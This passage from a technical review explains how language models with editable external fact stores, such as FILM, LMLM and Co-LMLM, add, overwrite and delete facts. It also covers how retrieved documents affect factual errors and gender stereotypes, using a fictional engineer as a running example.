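The vector c is the model's own prediction, computed from the blank without the fact memory. When λ is 1, the model uses only this prediction, and when λ is 0, it uses only the stored fact. The answer is the entity whose vector eᵢ gives the largest product eᵢᵀq.

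For example, suppose there are only three keys, with scores of 4 for (Charles Darwin, born in), 1 for (Charles Darwin, occupation) and 2 for null. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 7.4, so λ is 7.4/64.7, or 0.11. The stored birthplace then makes up 89% of the mix.

The model learned when to use the store from about 86 million training examples, each a Wikipedia passage with one entity blanked out. The store held 1.54 million triples from Wikidata about pairs of entities that often appear together on Wikipedia. Nobody had marked which triple, if any, each passage expressed, so the researchers used a rule of thumb. A key counted as correct if the passage mentioned its subject and its set contained the blanked-out entity. If no key met both conditions, the correct choice was null. Training minimised the sum of four losses:

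L = L_entity + L_context + L_fact + L_answer

L_entity penalises mistakes in identifying the passage's entities after the fourth layer, and L_context penalises the same kind of mistake after the last layer. L_fact penalises retrieving the wrong key, and L_answer penalises filling the blank with the wrong entity.

The rule for choosing keys works against corrections, which require the model to rely on the store even when the training text disagrees. Suppose the store already credits Wanjiru with the footbridge when training begins, but a Wikipedia passage credits the director. With the director's name blanked out, the passage still mentions the footbridge, but the store lists only Wanjiru as its designer. Unless another stored fact links the passage to the director, the rule marks null as correct, and training raises λ. The model therefore learns to rely on the store where it agrees with the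 text and to ignore it where it doesn't.

### Does the fact memory improve answers?

Verga and colleagues compared the model with Entities as Experts, the same model without the fact memory, on two question sets. FreebaseQA is mostly trivia, and WebQuestionsSP is mostly everyday questions. Because Wikidata lacks some of the answers, they also reported accuracy on only the questions that the store could answer.

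| Questions | Without fact memory | With fact memory |
|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA, all | 53.4% | 63.3% |
| FreebaseQA, answerable from the store | 59.1% | 73.9% |
| WebQuestionsSP, all | 46.3% | 56.1% |
| WebQuestionsSP, answerable from the store | 61.4% | 78.5% |

The gain was about 10 percentage points overall and 15 to 17 on questions the fact memory could answer. Nearly all of it depended on further training with example questions. Without that training, the fact memory raised accuracy on FreebaseQA from 18.3% to 19.7%.

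The gains are also limited by what the store contains. Only 51.3% of the WebQuestionsSP questions could be answered from FILM's store. On TriviaQA, a broader trivia set, FILM answered 29.1% correctly, while systems that searched the whole text of Wikipedia answered 57–68%. FILM did best on WebQuestionsSP questions that could be answered from its store and whose answers hadn't come up in the training questions. It answered 72.2% of those, 27 points more than a leading search-based system of the time.

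### Adding a fact

These results don't show that the model can use a fact it has never encountered in text. To test that, the researchers identified the pairs of entities that connect each question to its answer, such as Darwin and the United Kingdom, and removed every Wikipedia passage that mentioned both entities in a pair and every triple that linked them. They also dropped training questions that shared an answer with a test question, because 75% of FreebaseQA's test answers had also appeared as answers in training. They trained the model on what remained, then put the missing triples back into the store and changed nothing else.

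| | Nothing hidden | Facts hidden | Facts hidden, then added to the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA, with fact memory | 56.5% | 38.7% | 48.0% |
| FreebaseQA, without | 45.8% | 28.6% | – |
| WebQuestionsSP, with fact memory | 40.7% | 32.3% | 39.2% |
| WebQuestionsSP, without | 30.9% | 29.4% | – |

Adding the facts raised accuracy by 9.3 points on FreebaseQA and 6.9 on WebQuestionsSP. On FreebaseQA, that recovered about half of the accuracy lost by hiding them, and on WebQuestionsSP about four fifths. No weights changed, so the added triples must have caused the improvement.

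The comparison with the model that lacks a fact memory is harder to interpret. Verga and colleagues describe the two models as close when the facts were hidden, but they were 10 points apart on FreebaseQA. The fact memory can't have supplied the missing answers directly, so other triples may have helped the model guess. Only the 9.3-point rise measures what the added facts contributed.

The test also used new facts about entities the model already knew. Darwin and the United Kingdom still appeared in thousands of other passages, and each had a well-trained vector. Adding Wanjiru would mean adding a new entity as well as facts about her, which neither paper tried. When someone is missing from the entity list, the gap is therefore harder to fill than these results suggest.

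### Overwriting a fact

The 2020 paper's last experiment replaced the answer to every FreebaseQA test question with a plausible false one. Each false answer had to appear elsewhere as the object of a similar relation and share at least three Wikipedia categories with the original. The researchers changed the stored facts to match but did not change the text the model had learned from. The model gave the new answer to only 30% of the questions. With comparable training, it had answered 56.5% of the original questions correctly.

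Verga and colleagues explain that the hidden facts in the earlier test were only missing from the training text, whereas the overwritten facts contradicted it, which made it much harder to combine the store with the model's own prediction. They called for further research, although their conclusion described the model as "largely able" to answer the altered questions. They didn't report how often the model gave the old answer and how often it gave one that was neither old nor new.

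The mixing formula shows why contradiction matters. Suppose the model does have a vector for Wanjiru, (0, 1), and one for the director, (1, 0). The store credits Wanjiru with the footbridge, so f is (0, 1). If the training text never mentioned the footbridge's designer, the model's own prediction c might be (1, 1), which favours neither. The mix q is then (λ, 1), and the model names Wanjiru for any λ below 1.

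If a dozen articles credited the director and c is (5, 1), the mix becomes (5λ, 1), and the model names Wanjiru only if λ is below 0.2. If c is (10, 1), λ has to be below 0.1. At the 0.11 in the Darwin example, the model would still name the director, even after retrieving the right answer from the store and giving it 89% of the weight. The more strongly the model learned the error from the text, the less likely the correction is to work.

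### Why did FILM do better?

In 2021 Verga and colleagues repeated the overwriting test with the same pretrained model, which this time gave the new answer to 54.5% or 70.3% of the questions, depending on how many old facts they deleted.

The lower figure comes from the basic filter, which deletes the triple linking the question's subject to the old answer and adds the new one. The strict filter also deletes every other triple that contains either the subject or the old answer. The extra deletions matter because a question can mention several entities. If it mentions both Darwin and Cambridge, a leftover triple that places Cambridge in the United Kingdom can still produce the old answer even after Darwin's birthplace has been changed.

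The rise from 30% to 54.5% is harder to explain. The 2020 paper doesn't specify which related facts, if any, the researchers deleted. They also changed how long they trained the model on questions. In 2020 they stopped when it did best on a set of unaltered questions, where text and store agreed, so this didn't favour a model that relied on the store. In 2021 they trained for a fixed 10,000 steps. The published paper doesn't mention the 30% figure or separate the effects of these changes. Only the difference between the two filters has a clear cause, since the same model gained 15.8 points when the researchers deleted more old facts.

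The strict filter also makes the test much easier. After it removes everything else about Darwin, the new fact is probably the only one left with him as its subject, so the model hardly needs to identify the relation. This may be why its accuracy of 70.3% is higher than its accuracy on unaltered questions. Verga and colleagues present the two filters as rough bounds on the model's ability, and the lower bound is more relevant to someone who wants to correct a single fact.

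Nobody could maintain a real knowledge base with the strict filter. Suppose a store records everyone's gender and wrongly lists Wanjiru, a woman, as male. Correcting that entry with the filter would delete every other fact about her and every triple that contains "male", including the gender of every man in the store.

In a separate test of the 2020 model, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) also found that changing the store was often not enough. In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, they altered 32 facts in the store and got the new answer 46.9% of the time. Accuracy on other facts stayed at exactly 60.4%, which is an advantage over editing weights. To reach 75% on the altered facts, they also had to retrain the weights that connect the memory to the model's predictions, which lowered accuracy on other facts by 3 points. BERT-Large, which has no store, reached 77.5% with a loss of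 less than 4 points. These figures are rough because they come from only 32 facts, but they led Zhu and colleagues to conclude that a model with a fact memory isn't necessarily better at updating facts.

### Later designs reduce the model's say

More recent work suggests that the mixing weight was a large part of the problem. *Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) connected the same filled store to a model in two ways. When a learned component set the store's weight for each word, question-answering scores rose by only 0.75 to 1.23 points. The component had learned to set the weight while the store was empty or nearly so, and it kept giving the store little weight after it was filled. When the store bypassed this component, scores rose by 7.87 to 8.86 points.

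In the bypass, a separate check estimates whether the retrieved answer is correct. If the answer passes, it gets a fixed weight of 0.8. The stored answer and the model's own prediction are mixed as probabilities, so the model's prediction can contribute at most 0.2 and the stored answer always scores highest. The vectors in Facts as Experts had no such limit, so a strong c could outweigh a stored fact even when the fact had 89% of the weight.

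Lu and colleagues tested this on 200 questions that each of two models had answered wrongly. After they wrote the right answers into the store, one model answered 99.5% correctly and the other 100%. Only one of 400 previously correct answers changed. However, the questions used exactly the same wording as the stored facts, so the result doesn't show whether the corrections work when a question is worded differently. The check also uses the probability the model assigns to the stored answer, so a strong enough stereotype could in principle still block a correction.

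*KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) avoids mixing. Its model writes a query with a subject and a relation, and a program copies the object from the knowledge base straight into the text. To test overwriting, the researchers gave each of 400 entities the facts of another entity of the same kind, so that Paris might get London's population and area. The model gave the new answer 96.1% of the time without retraining, and did almost as well on famous entities as on obscure ones. An ordinary model with the same facts in its prompt gave the new answer 87.3% of the time, and only 77.8% of the time for the most famous entities.

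Most of KARLA's remaining errors came from choosing the wrong relation or the wrong entity. When the knowledge base has no matching fact, the model completes the sentence from its weights. (The key-and-value design has also continued: Wang, Isazawa and colleagues (2024), in *KBLaM*, fitted more than 10,000 separately editable triples into a model with 8 billion parameters.)

### What follows for bias?

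Facts as Experts did fairly well at adding facts about entities it already had, which resembles filling a coverage gap, but badly at overwriting existing facts, which resembles correcting a repeated falsehood. The errors that the training text repeats most often are likely to be the hardest to correct this way.

Correcting a stereotyped guess may be more like overwriting a fact than adding one, even though the model has no fact about the person to replace. Ni and colleagues found that models are often confident in their wrong guesses, and a new triple has to outweigh such a guess just as it would a false fact. The experiment on adding facts doesn't show how often the guess persists, because it didn't separate questions on which the model had a confident wrong answer from those on which it had none.

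None of these experiments measured social bias or compared results by gender, race or region, so they neither support nor refute the 2020 paper's claim about bias. In the overwriting test, the researchers chose replacement answers that were plausible, not ones that contradicted a stereotype. They also trained their model on Wikipedia, so they never tested their main proposal, which was to let trusted facts make up for the faults of unvetted web text.

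The published version is more cautious. Its abstract doesn't mention bias, as the 2020 abstract did, and in a closing ethics statement Verga and colleagues say only that they hope readable and editable memories will help people "more readily identify and remedy some of these failures". A simple, direct test would be to overwrite one group of errors that follow a stereotype and another that don't, then check whether the model gives the corrected answer equally often for both groups.

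Even a model that passed this test might still call Wanjiru "he". In both Facts as Experts and FILM, the retrieved fact affects only which entity fills a blank, and a pronoun isn't an entity. If the model had a vector for her and the store contained the triple (Wanjiru, gender, female), the model could correctly answer a question about her gender, but it would choose pronouns using the probabilities it had learned from text.

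## Can a model be trained to keep facts out of its weights?

In Facts as Experts, the prediction the model had learned from text often overrode a stored fact. Researchers at Cornell University have tried to prevent this by training models to look up specific facts instead of learning them. The method works fairly well for names, dates and places. But by design it keeps general knowledge in the weights, and that probably includes most of what a model has learned about groups of people.

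### Hiding the answer from the loss

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) introduced the first of these models in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. They renamed the models limited memory language models, or LMLMs, in the published version, *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2026).

Zhao and colleagues distinguish specific knowledge from common knowledge. A sentence about Napoleon's birth may give a date, a town and his mother's name, which are specific to him. It also relies on common knowledge, such as the fact that everyone has a mother and is born somewhere. They argue that common knowledge belongs in the weights because it applies in many contexts, whereas a specific fact takes effort to memorise and helps in only a few.

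To separate specific facts from the rest of the text, the researchers had GPT-4o mark them in a small sample of passages. They discarded marks that were badly formed or hard to predict from the preceding text, then trained a smaller model on the rest. That model annotated about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, producing a database of 54.6 million triples and a copy of the text with a lookup inserted before each fact.

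Suppose the text contains the sentence "Wanjiru was born in Nyeri". After annotation it would read:

Wanjiru was born in [Wanjiru, birthplace → Nyeri] Nyeri.

| Part of the sentence | Who supplies it when the model is in use | Does it count in training? |
|---|---|---|
| "Wanjiru was born in" | The model | Yes |
| The query "Wanjiru, birthplace" | The model | Yes |
| The returned value, "Nyeri" | The database | No |
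| The marker that closes the lookup | The program | No |
| The final "Nyeri" | The model | Yes |

Training minimises the usual loss with the returned values left out:

L(θ) = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the parameters and xₜ for the t-th token. The mask mₜ is 0 for a returned value and its closing marker, and 1 for everything else.

The final "Nyeri" still counts towards the loss, but the model no longer has to memorise it. If an ordinary model gives "Nyeri" a probability of 1%, its loss on that word is 4.6, and training adjusts the weights to make the word more likely. An LMLM already has "Nyeri" in its context from the lookup, so it might give the word a probability of 95% by copying it. Its loss would then be 0.05, and training on the word would hardly change the weights.

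When someone uses the model, it writes "Wanjiru was born in" and then the query. A program compares the query with the stored triples and inserts the value from the closest one, or the word "unknown" if nothing is similar enough. The model then continues the sentence.

This training avoids a problem with Facts as Experts, whose store came from Wikidata and sometimes conflicted with the training text. An LMLM's database comes from the same sentences the model trains on, so copying the returned value is almost always right, and the model learns to do it. But the database also starts out with the text's mistakes. If the corpus wrongly credits the footbridge to the director of Wanjiru's firm, the database will too, although someone can find and correct the entry.

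### Searching with a hidden state

Many facts don't fit neatly into a triple, and a model can phrase a query badly. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *CO-LMLM* (continuous-query limited memory language model) by storing short pieces of text and letting the model search for them with a vector.

Again a large model, here Gemini 3.1 Pro, annotated a sample, and smaller models learned from it to annotate the rest. One of them marks each fact in the text. Another writes a question that the fact answers, such as "Where was Wanjiru born?", along with a paraphrase of the answer. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

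L = L_next + 0.25 L_match

L_next = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over positions t outside the marked facts

The marker that opens a fact does count in L_next, because the model has to learn when to look something up. L_match teaches it what to look for. Let fᵢ be the model's hidden representation at the opening marker of fact i, and qᵢ its representation at the end of the matching question, both scaled to length 1. For each fact in a batch, the loss is

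ℓᵢ = −log [exp(fᵢ·qᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(fᵢ·qₖ/τ)], with τ = 0.07

L_match averages this with the same calculation in the other direction, from questions to facts. Suppose the batch has only two questions, and the marker after "Wanjiru was born in" has a similarity of 0.8 to the question about her birthplace and 0.5 to the one about the director's. Dividing by 0.07 magnifies the difference, so the right question gets 98.6% of the weight and the loss is 0.014. If both similarities were 0.8, the loss would be 0.69. Two sentences that state her birthplace in different words will have similar questions, so their markers should end up with similar representations.

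After training, the researchers ran the model over the annotated text again. For each fact, they stored the representation at the opening marker as the key, and the fact's words, with a link to the source document, as the value. Wikipedia yielded about 240 million entries, compared with 145 million when they extracted triples from the same corpus.

In use, the model writes "Wanjiru was born in" and then an opening marker. A program finds the stored key closest to the model's representation at that point and inserts the text stored with that key, "Nyeri". The model then generates its own wording of the answer. If no key is similar enough, the model completes the sentence from its weights.

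An auditor can therefore read what the search returned and check the document it came from. But the query is a list of numbers, so the auditor can't tell what the model was searching for, whereas an LMLM's query is readable text, such as "Wanjiru, birthplace".

### Do the answers improve?

Feldman and colleagues compared Co-LMLM with a standard model of the same size (360 million parameters) trained on the same Wikipedia text. They also tested Co-LMLM with its lookups blocked.

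| Test | Standard model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, store off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA (questions about obscure subjects) | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified (hard short questions) | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| T-REx (completing a factual statement) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore (supported claims in biographies) | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

All the figures are percentages. For FactScore, a model writes biographies, a program splits them into single claims, and the score is the share of claims that a trusted source supports.

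The PopQA result matters most for coverage gaps, because the questions are about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month. But every subject in the test has a Wikipedia page, and Wanjiru doesn't, so a store built from Wikipedia wouldn't help her until someone added her.

A version of Co-LMLM trained on 90 billion tokens of web text scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, about the same as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other two models had to answer from their weights, so the comparison shows how much a store can add to a very small model, not that the small model is better at recalling facts.

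The original LMLM made similar gains. With 382 million parameters, it scored 31.9% on FactScore, compared with 14.0% for a matched standard model. Its score was close to the 34.0% scored by Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters.

It is less clear how much better Co-LMLM is than LMLM. Feldman and colleagues rebuilt LMLM with better annotations and describe their version as stronger than the original. But it answered only 26.6% of PopQA questions correctly, while Zhao and colleagues had reported 50.8% for the original, which is higher than Co-LMLM's score. The two papers used different base architectures and test settings, and their standard models' scores also differ, so Co-LMLM's advantage in a fair comparison may be smaller than the newer paper suggests.

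Both kinds of model seem to use retrieved facts reliably. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 PopQA answers from the web-trained Co-LMLM, of which 45 were wrong. The search had returned the wrong text in 32 of these cases, the model hadn't searched for the answer in 12, and it had failed to use a correct result in only one. When the model was asked who directed the film *The Photo*, for example, the search returned the name of a cinematographer and text about a photographic magazine. A question about Wanjiru could fail in the same way if the store had no entry for her but many about other engineers.

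### Deleting an invented author

Both teams tested deletion on TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs about each. Because the authors don't exist, a model can't have learned about them from any other text.

The test goes as follows:

1. Train a model on all 200 authors.
2. Try to make it forget some of them, in this case 5%, or ten authors.
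3. Train a second model only on the other 190.
4. Compare the two models' behaviour on questions about the ten authors.

If the unlearning worked, the first model should behave as though it had never encountered the invented authors it was meant to forget. The measure of forgetting is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the two models, and a value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between them. A separate score, called model utility, measures how well the first model still performs on the remaining invented authors, on real authors and on general facts.

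To remove the facts about the ten authors, the researchers deleted those authors' entries from the store and left the weights unchanged. Both LMLM and Co-LMLM passed the test with no loss of utility. The main competing method, negative preference optimisation, trains the model further to make the unwanted answers less likely, but this also damaged its answers about authors whose facts were meant to be kept.

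This is a clear advantage over editing weights, but TOFU is an easy case. Facts about the ten authors appeared only in a small training set whose annotations the researchers controlled, so they knew which entries to delete. A real person's facts may be scattered over many pages. A p-value above 0.05 also means only that the test found no difference, which doesn't prove there is none. For the LMLM result, Zhao and colleagues took an ordinary Llama model with 1 billion parameters, rather than one they had pre-trained with lookups, and taught it to use lookups before adding the invented authors. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about facts learned during pre-training. Co-LMLM's result is better evidence, since that model had used lookups from the start.

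### Other routes to a deleted fact

Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested the released LMLM on ordinary facts in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*. They deleted a fact and every entry that expressed it under another name, then asked the model about it with the store on and with the store off. Across 12,228 such tests, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time with the store off.

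With the store on, the model still gave the answer more often, because other entries led to it. In one test, they deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States. An entry giving it as the seat of government remained, and the model still answered "Washington, D.C."

The model still gave 0.7% of the deleted answers with the full Wikipedia database, and 13.6% with small databases that the researchers had deliberately filled with near-restatements. It had answered only about 33% of the small-database questions correctly before the deletion, so roughly two fifths of its correct answers survived. The audit's settings may have inflated these figures, because the program returned the closest entry even when none was a good match, whereas the original design returns "unknown".

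For someone correcting a false statement, other entries that nearly restate it are probably a bigger problem than facts left in the model's weights. An editor could change the designer of the Mill Road footbridge to Wanjiru and overlook another entry that lists the bridge among the director's notable works. Raeesi and Roed conclude that whoever runs the database largely determines what the system forgets, and warn that a low score with the store off doesn't guarantee that a deletion is complete.

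Co-LMLM could make this harder, because it stores an entry for every marked mention of a fact. If a dozen websites copied the article that credited the director, a store built from the web would contain a dozen false entries, and the search might return any of them. Repetition could therefore still make the false answer more likely, although an editor could trace each entry to its source. Neither team's deletion tests covered this.

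### What the weights still contain

A model's residual knowledge is the set of facts it can still state or guess with its store switched off. Without its store, the 360-million-parameter Co-LMLM's accuracy on T-REx fell from 47.4% to 27.4%, while the standard model, which learned facts in the usual way, scored 46.3%. So training kept a good deal of factual knowledge out of the weights, but Co-LMLM still got more than half as many answers right as the standard model.

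The other tests in the table are less informative about whether the training keeps facts out of the weights. On TriviaQA, Co-LMLM fell from 31.4% to 6.0% without its store, which shows that it depends on the store. But the standard model scored only 7.5%, so there was little in its weights for the new training to remove. On FactScore, Co-LMLM without its store scored 18.7%, against 10.0% for the standard model. The score counts only the share of claims that are right, so Co-LMLM may have done better by writing vaguer biographies.

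Some of the remaining T-REx accuracy could come from facts memorized in the weights. Feldman and colleagues checked their annotators on 25 Wikipedia articles and found that the annotators had missed 19 of 723 facts. At that rate, five or six million factual statements in Wikipedia would have stayed in the ordinary training text. Facts could also leak into the weights through wrongly worded questions.

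But much of it is probably guesswork. One T-REx item reads "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian …". The expected answer is "actor", and a model gets credit if the right word is among the first five it writes. A model that has never read about Sahni could guess this from what it has learned about Indian people with Wikipedia pages. Models can also guess answers from names, as *E-BERT* showed for BERT. On SimpleQA Verified, where guessing seldom works, Co-LMLM scored 0.7% without its store.

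This is an inference, because neither team separated memory from guessing. They could do so by replacing the people in T-REx with invented ones who have similar names and descriptions. Any remaining accuracy would have to come from guessing.

Raeesi and Roed's figure of 0.11% is also inconclusive. In their test, the model still made its lookups with the store off, and each one returned "unknown". A model that has just read that word is unlikely to guess. Feldman and colleagues blocked lookups altogether, so their model had to write something.

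Guesses matter more for bias than leftover facts do, because the model relies on guesses when the store has no entry for a person. If most of the residual knowledge is guesswork, moving facts into a store removes much of the model's information about individuals but leaves its assumptions about their groups.

### Which designs let a person change an entry?

Other designs also separate facts from the rest of a model, but not all of them produce something that people can read or correct.

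| Design | What an entry consists of | Can a person read it? | Can a person change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM | A triple | Yes | Yes |
| Co-LMLM | A piece of text with its source | Yes, except for the key | Yes |
| KARLA | A triple in an existing knowledge base | Yes | Yes |
| KBLaM | A triple converted into vectors | Only in its original form | Yes, by converting it again |
| Learned memory layers | Vectors set by training | No | Not directly |
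| Natively unlearnable models | Probably a set of parameters | Probably not | Probably only by removing it |

KARLA uses a masked loss like LMLM's, but it starts from models that have already learned facts through ordinary pre-training. Crespin and colleagues make 10% of lookups fail during training so that the model learns to fall back on its weights. This makes the system more useful, but when asked about a person who has no entry, it will give whatever answer the original model would have guessed.

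KBLaM needs no retraining when a triple changes, but it compares the input with every stored triple, so Crespin and colleagues consider it suitable only for small knowledge bases.

Learned memory layers add a large table of vectors to the network, and training fills in the table. They can improve factual accuracy, but Feldman and colleagues point out that nobody can directly inspect or edit the contents. An auditor looking for Wanjiru would have the same trouble as with ordinary weights.

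Gaurav Ghosal, Pratyush Maini and Aditi Raghunathan proposed natively unlearnable models in 2026. Their earlier method, memorization sinks, confines memorised text to particular neurons so that developers can remove it later. If the newer models work similarly, they could help with deletion, but a person still couldn't open an entry and replace the director's name with Wanjiru's.

### Why generalisations stay in the weights

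LMLM and Co-LMLM meet this criterion for specific facts, but they deliberately have no entries for generalisations. The instructions for annotating Co-LMLM's training text exclude common knowledge and "actions implied by someone's role", such as a firefighter putting out a fire. Such sentences stay in the text and count fully in the loss.

A stereotype can enter the weights in the same way. Unless the annotators mark pronouns as facts, training still pushes the model to match how often each pronoun appears in the text, whatever the store contains about Wanjiru.

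However, masking might weaken some stereotypes. The instructions call for marking a named person's profession. In "Wanjiru is a civil engineer", the model would learn to look up "civil engineer" instead of predicting it from a Kenyan woman's name. It would be trained less to guess professions from names, but just as much to guess pronouns from professions. This too is an inference from how the losses work, and the T-REx score without the store suggests that the model still guesses often.

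A model-written biography of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura in the 2025 LMLM paper illustrates the limit. The model looked up his position, team, birthplace and date of birth. It wrote "he" throughout without looking up his gender, and it also wrote, without a lookup, that he had played baseball as a boy and took up football after watching a match. The pronoun was correct, but both it and the childhood story came from the model's weights, so correcting the database entries wouldn't necessarily have changed either.

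Moving only some facts into the store could make a stereotype worse. Zhao and colleagues tried ranking facts by how much a lookup lowered the loss, and moving the hardest to predict first. Suppose the training text states the gender of 100 engineers, 85 of them men, and a standard model gives "man" a probability of 85%. Its loss is 0.16 for each man and 1.90 for each woman, so if developers moved only the hardest 15 facts to the database, they would move all 15 women. The weights would then learn only from the men, and the model would predict "man" for almost any engineer without an entry. Moving every marked fact avoids this problem, and it gave the best factual accuracy in their experiments. But they warn that moving easily inferred facts may harm a model's general abilities, so a developer might have a reason to leave some of them in the weights.

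No one has tested any of this directly. The papers on LMLM and Co-LMLM report no results on a bias benchmark, and neither does Raeesi and Roed's audit. The published LMLM paper mentions bias only in its ethics statement, as a general risk of language models. A first test could be simple, because the researchers have already trained matched standard models. Someone could give each model and its standard match the same prompts about people missing from the store, then compare the pronouns and professions the two models write.

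The models are also very small. The largest pre-trained with either method has 382 million parameters, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested a model with more than 4,000 times as many. On five tests of general language understanding, the 360-million-parameter Co-LMLM averaged 40.6%, compared with 41.8% for the standard model and 30.7% for random guessing. A larger model would need fewer repetitions to memorise the facts that annotators miss, and would probably be better at inferring a person's characteristics from context. Models the size of current chatbots could therefore keep a quite different share of their knowledge in their weights.

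Developers could also extend the annotation to gender, so that the model looks it up before writing a person's first pronoun. That would help everyone with an entry. For anyone without one, developers would still have to decide what the model should write, such as "they" or the person's name.

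## Does giving a model retrieved sources reduce its biases?

LMLM and Co-LMLM need special training, and an existing chatbot can't use their stores without it. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the most widely used form of external knowledge, works with almost any model. A program finds documents related to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model answers using both the documents and its weights. RAG can correct a model's errors about a particular person if a good document exists and the search finds it. It doesn't reliably reduce stereotypes, and in some tests it made them worse.

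In a typical retrieval system, a program splits documents into passages, and a small neural network called an embedder turns each passage and the question into vectors. The program then returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. Chatbots with web search instead write their own queries, send them to a search engine and read some of the results.

If such a system gives the wrong designer for the Mill Road footbridge, the error may have one of three causes. The sources may not name Wanjiru, or one of them may credit the director. The search may have missed a page that names her. Or the model may have received the right page and not used it. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, adding documents won't help if the search misses relevant ones already in the collection.

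### When a document contradicts the weights

In the 2020 fact memory, a stored fact that contradicted the training text usually failed to change the answer. Text in the input has much more influence on recent models. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions, such as who directed a particular film, and put one false sentence before each one. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence. For the middle column, the model first answered from its weights and then saw the sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed. The last column covers only 100 of the questions.

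| Model | Sentence before the question | Sentence after the model's own answer | Model told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

The instruction had the largest effect on whether models followed the document. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. How well known the fact was mattered mainly when a model had already given an answer. In that case, Claude gave up its answer on 95% of the most obscure third of the questions, but on only 72% of the best-known third.

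Earlier studies disagreed about how often models follow a document that contradicts their own answer. Jeripity Venkata cites one in which models kept their answer about 47% of the time and another in which they followed the document about 96% of the time, and attributes the difference to the quality of the text. The first study swapped a name in an existing passage, so the surrounding details still fitted the original answer, while the second used fluent passages written to support the new one.

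In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found a similar effect in 31 open models, using prompts that gave a country the wrong capital and then asked for the capital. Replacing the bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the false answer. Larger models generally gave the memorised answer more often. Post-training made one family of models rely more on the input and another rely less on it, and rewording the question changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points. A model therefore has no fixed tendency to answer from its documents or from its weights, so a developer has to test the whole system with the prompts it will use.

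These results are fairly encouraging for Wanjiru. Because she is an obscure engineer, a single clear page about her should usually override a model's guess. In one of Jeripity Venkata's tests, Llama gave up its wrong answers more often than its right ones (83% against 57%), though the other four models showed no clear difference. But every sentence given to the models in that study was false. A model that accepts the planning documents this easily would also accept the newspaper article crediting the director.

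If the search returns conflicting passages, the model's weights may determine which one it follows. Jeripity Venkata cites two studies in which models preferred the passage that agreed with what they had already learned. A model that associates bridges with the director could therefore read the correct page and still name him. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that models relied more on their weights when the text they were given was less plausible. If a true statement that goes against a stereotype seems less plausible to a model than one that fits it, which is possible, the corrections that matter most for bias would be the least effective. None of these three studies compared statements that fit a stereotype with statements that go against one.

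### What stereotyped documents do

A model may also retrieve documents that don't answer the question but do contain stereotypes. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) tested this with BBQ (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering), a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. In the paper's example, a board meeting can't start on time because a man and a woman are late, and the question is which of them was the secretary. This version is ambiguous, so the right answer is "unknown". The disambiguated version adds that the woman was running the meeting and the man was taking notes, so the right answer is "the man".

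For ambiguous questions, the bias score is

Diff-Bias = (nₛ − n_c) / n

Here nₛ is the number of answers that fit the stereotype, n_c the number that go against it, and n the number of questions. Zhang and colleagues multiply the score by 100. If a model answers "unknown" to 880 of 1,000 questions, picks the stereotyped person in 90 and the other person in 30, its score is 6. A model that never answers "unknown" but guesses each way equally often scores 0, so the score has to be read together with accuracy. For disambiguated questions, Diff-Bias is the model's accuracy when the right answer fits the stereotype minus its accuracy when it doesn't.

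The documents were 64,142 single sentences about gender, age, race and religion, taken from nine datasets made for studying bias. They came in pairs, such as "women don't know how to drive" and the same sentence about men. This let the researchers build one collection of stereotypes, one of anti-stereotypes and one with both. For each question, the model received the ten closest sentences from one collection. These are some of the scores for gender on ambiguous questions:

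| Model | No retrieval | Stereotyped | Both kinds | Anti-stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | −0.45 | 12.21 | 5.80 | 0.79 |
| o4-mini | 2.12 | 9.67 | 7.24 | 4.81 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.16 | 14.53 | 11.31 | 4.51 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 5.65 | 14.68 | 6.80 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-Instruct | −2.83 | 6.30 | 0.69 | −10.47 |

Stereotyped documents raised the bias score of all 16 models tested, and for 10 of them the rise was clearly larger than chance. Qwen-72B-Instruct had been almost perfectly balanced without retrieval, so a model that does well on an ordinary bias test can still be biased when given documents. o4-mini's score of 9.67 means that it gave a stereotyped answer to at least 9.67% of questions whose right answer was "unknown".

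Anti-stereotyped documents lowered the bias scores of 13 models, in some cases far enough to reverse the bias. Zhang and colleagues' table shows small increases for three others, including o4-mini (from 2.12 to 4.81), although they write that the score fell for every model. None of the three increases was clearly larger than chance.

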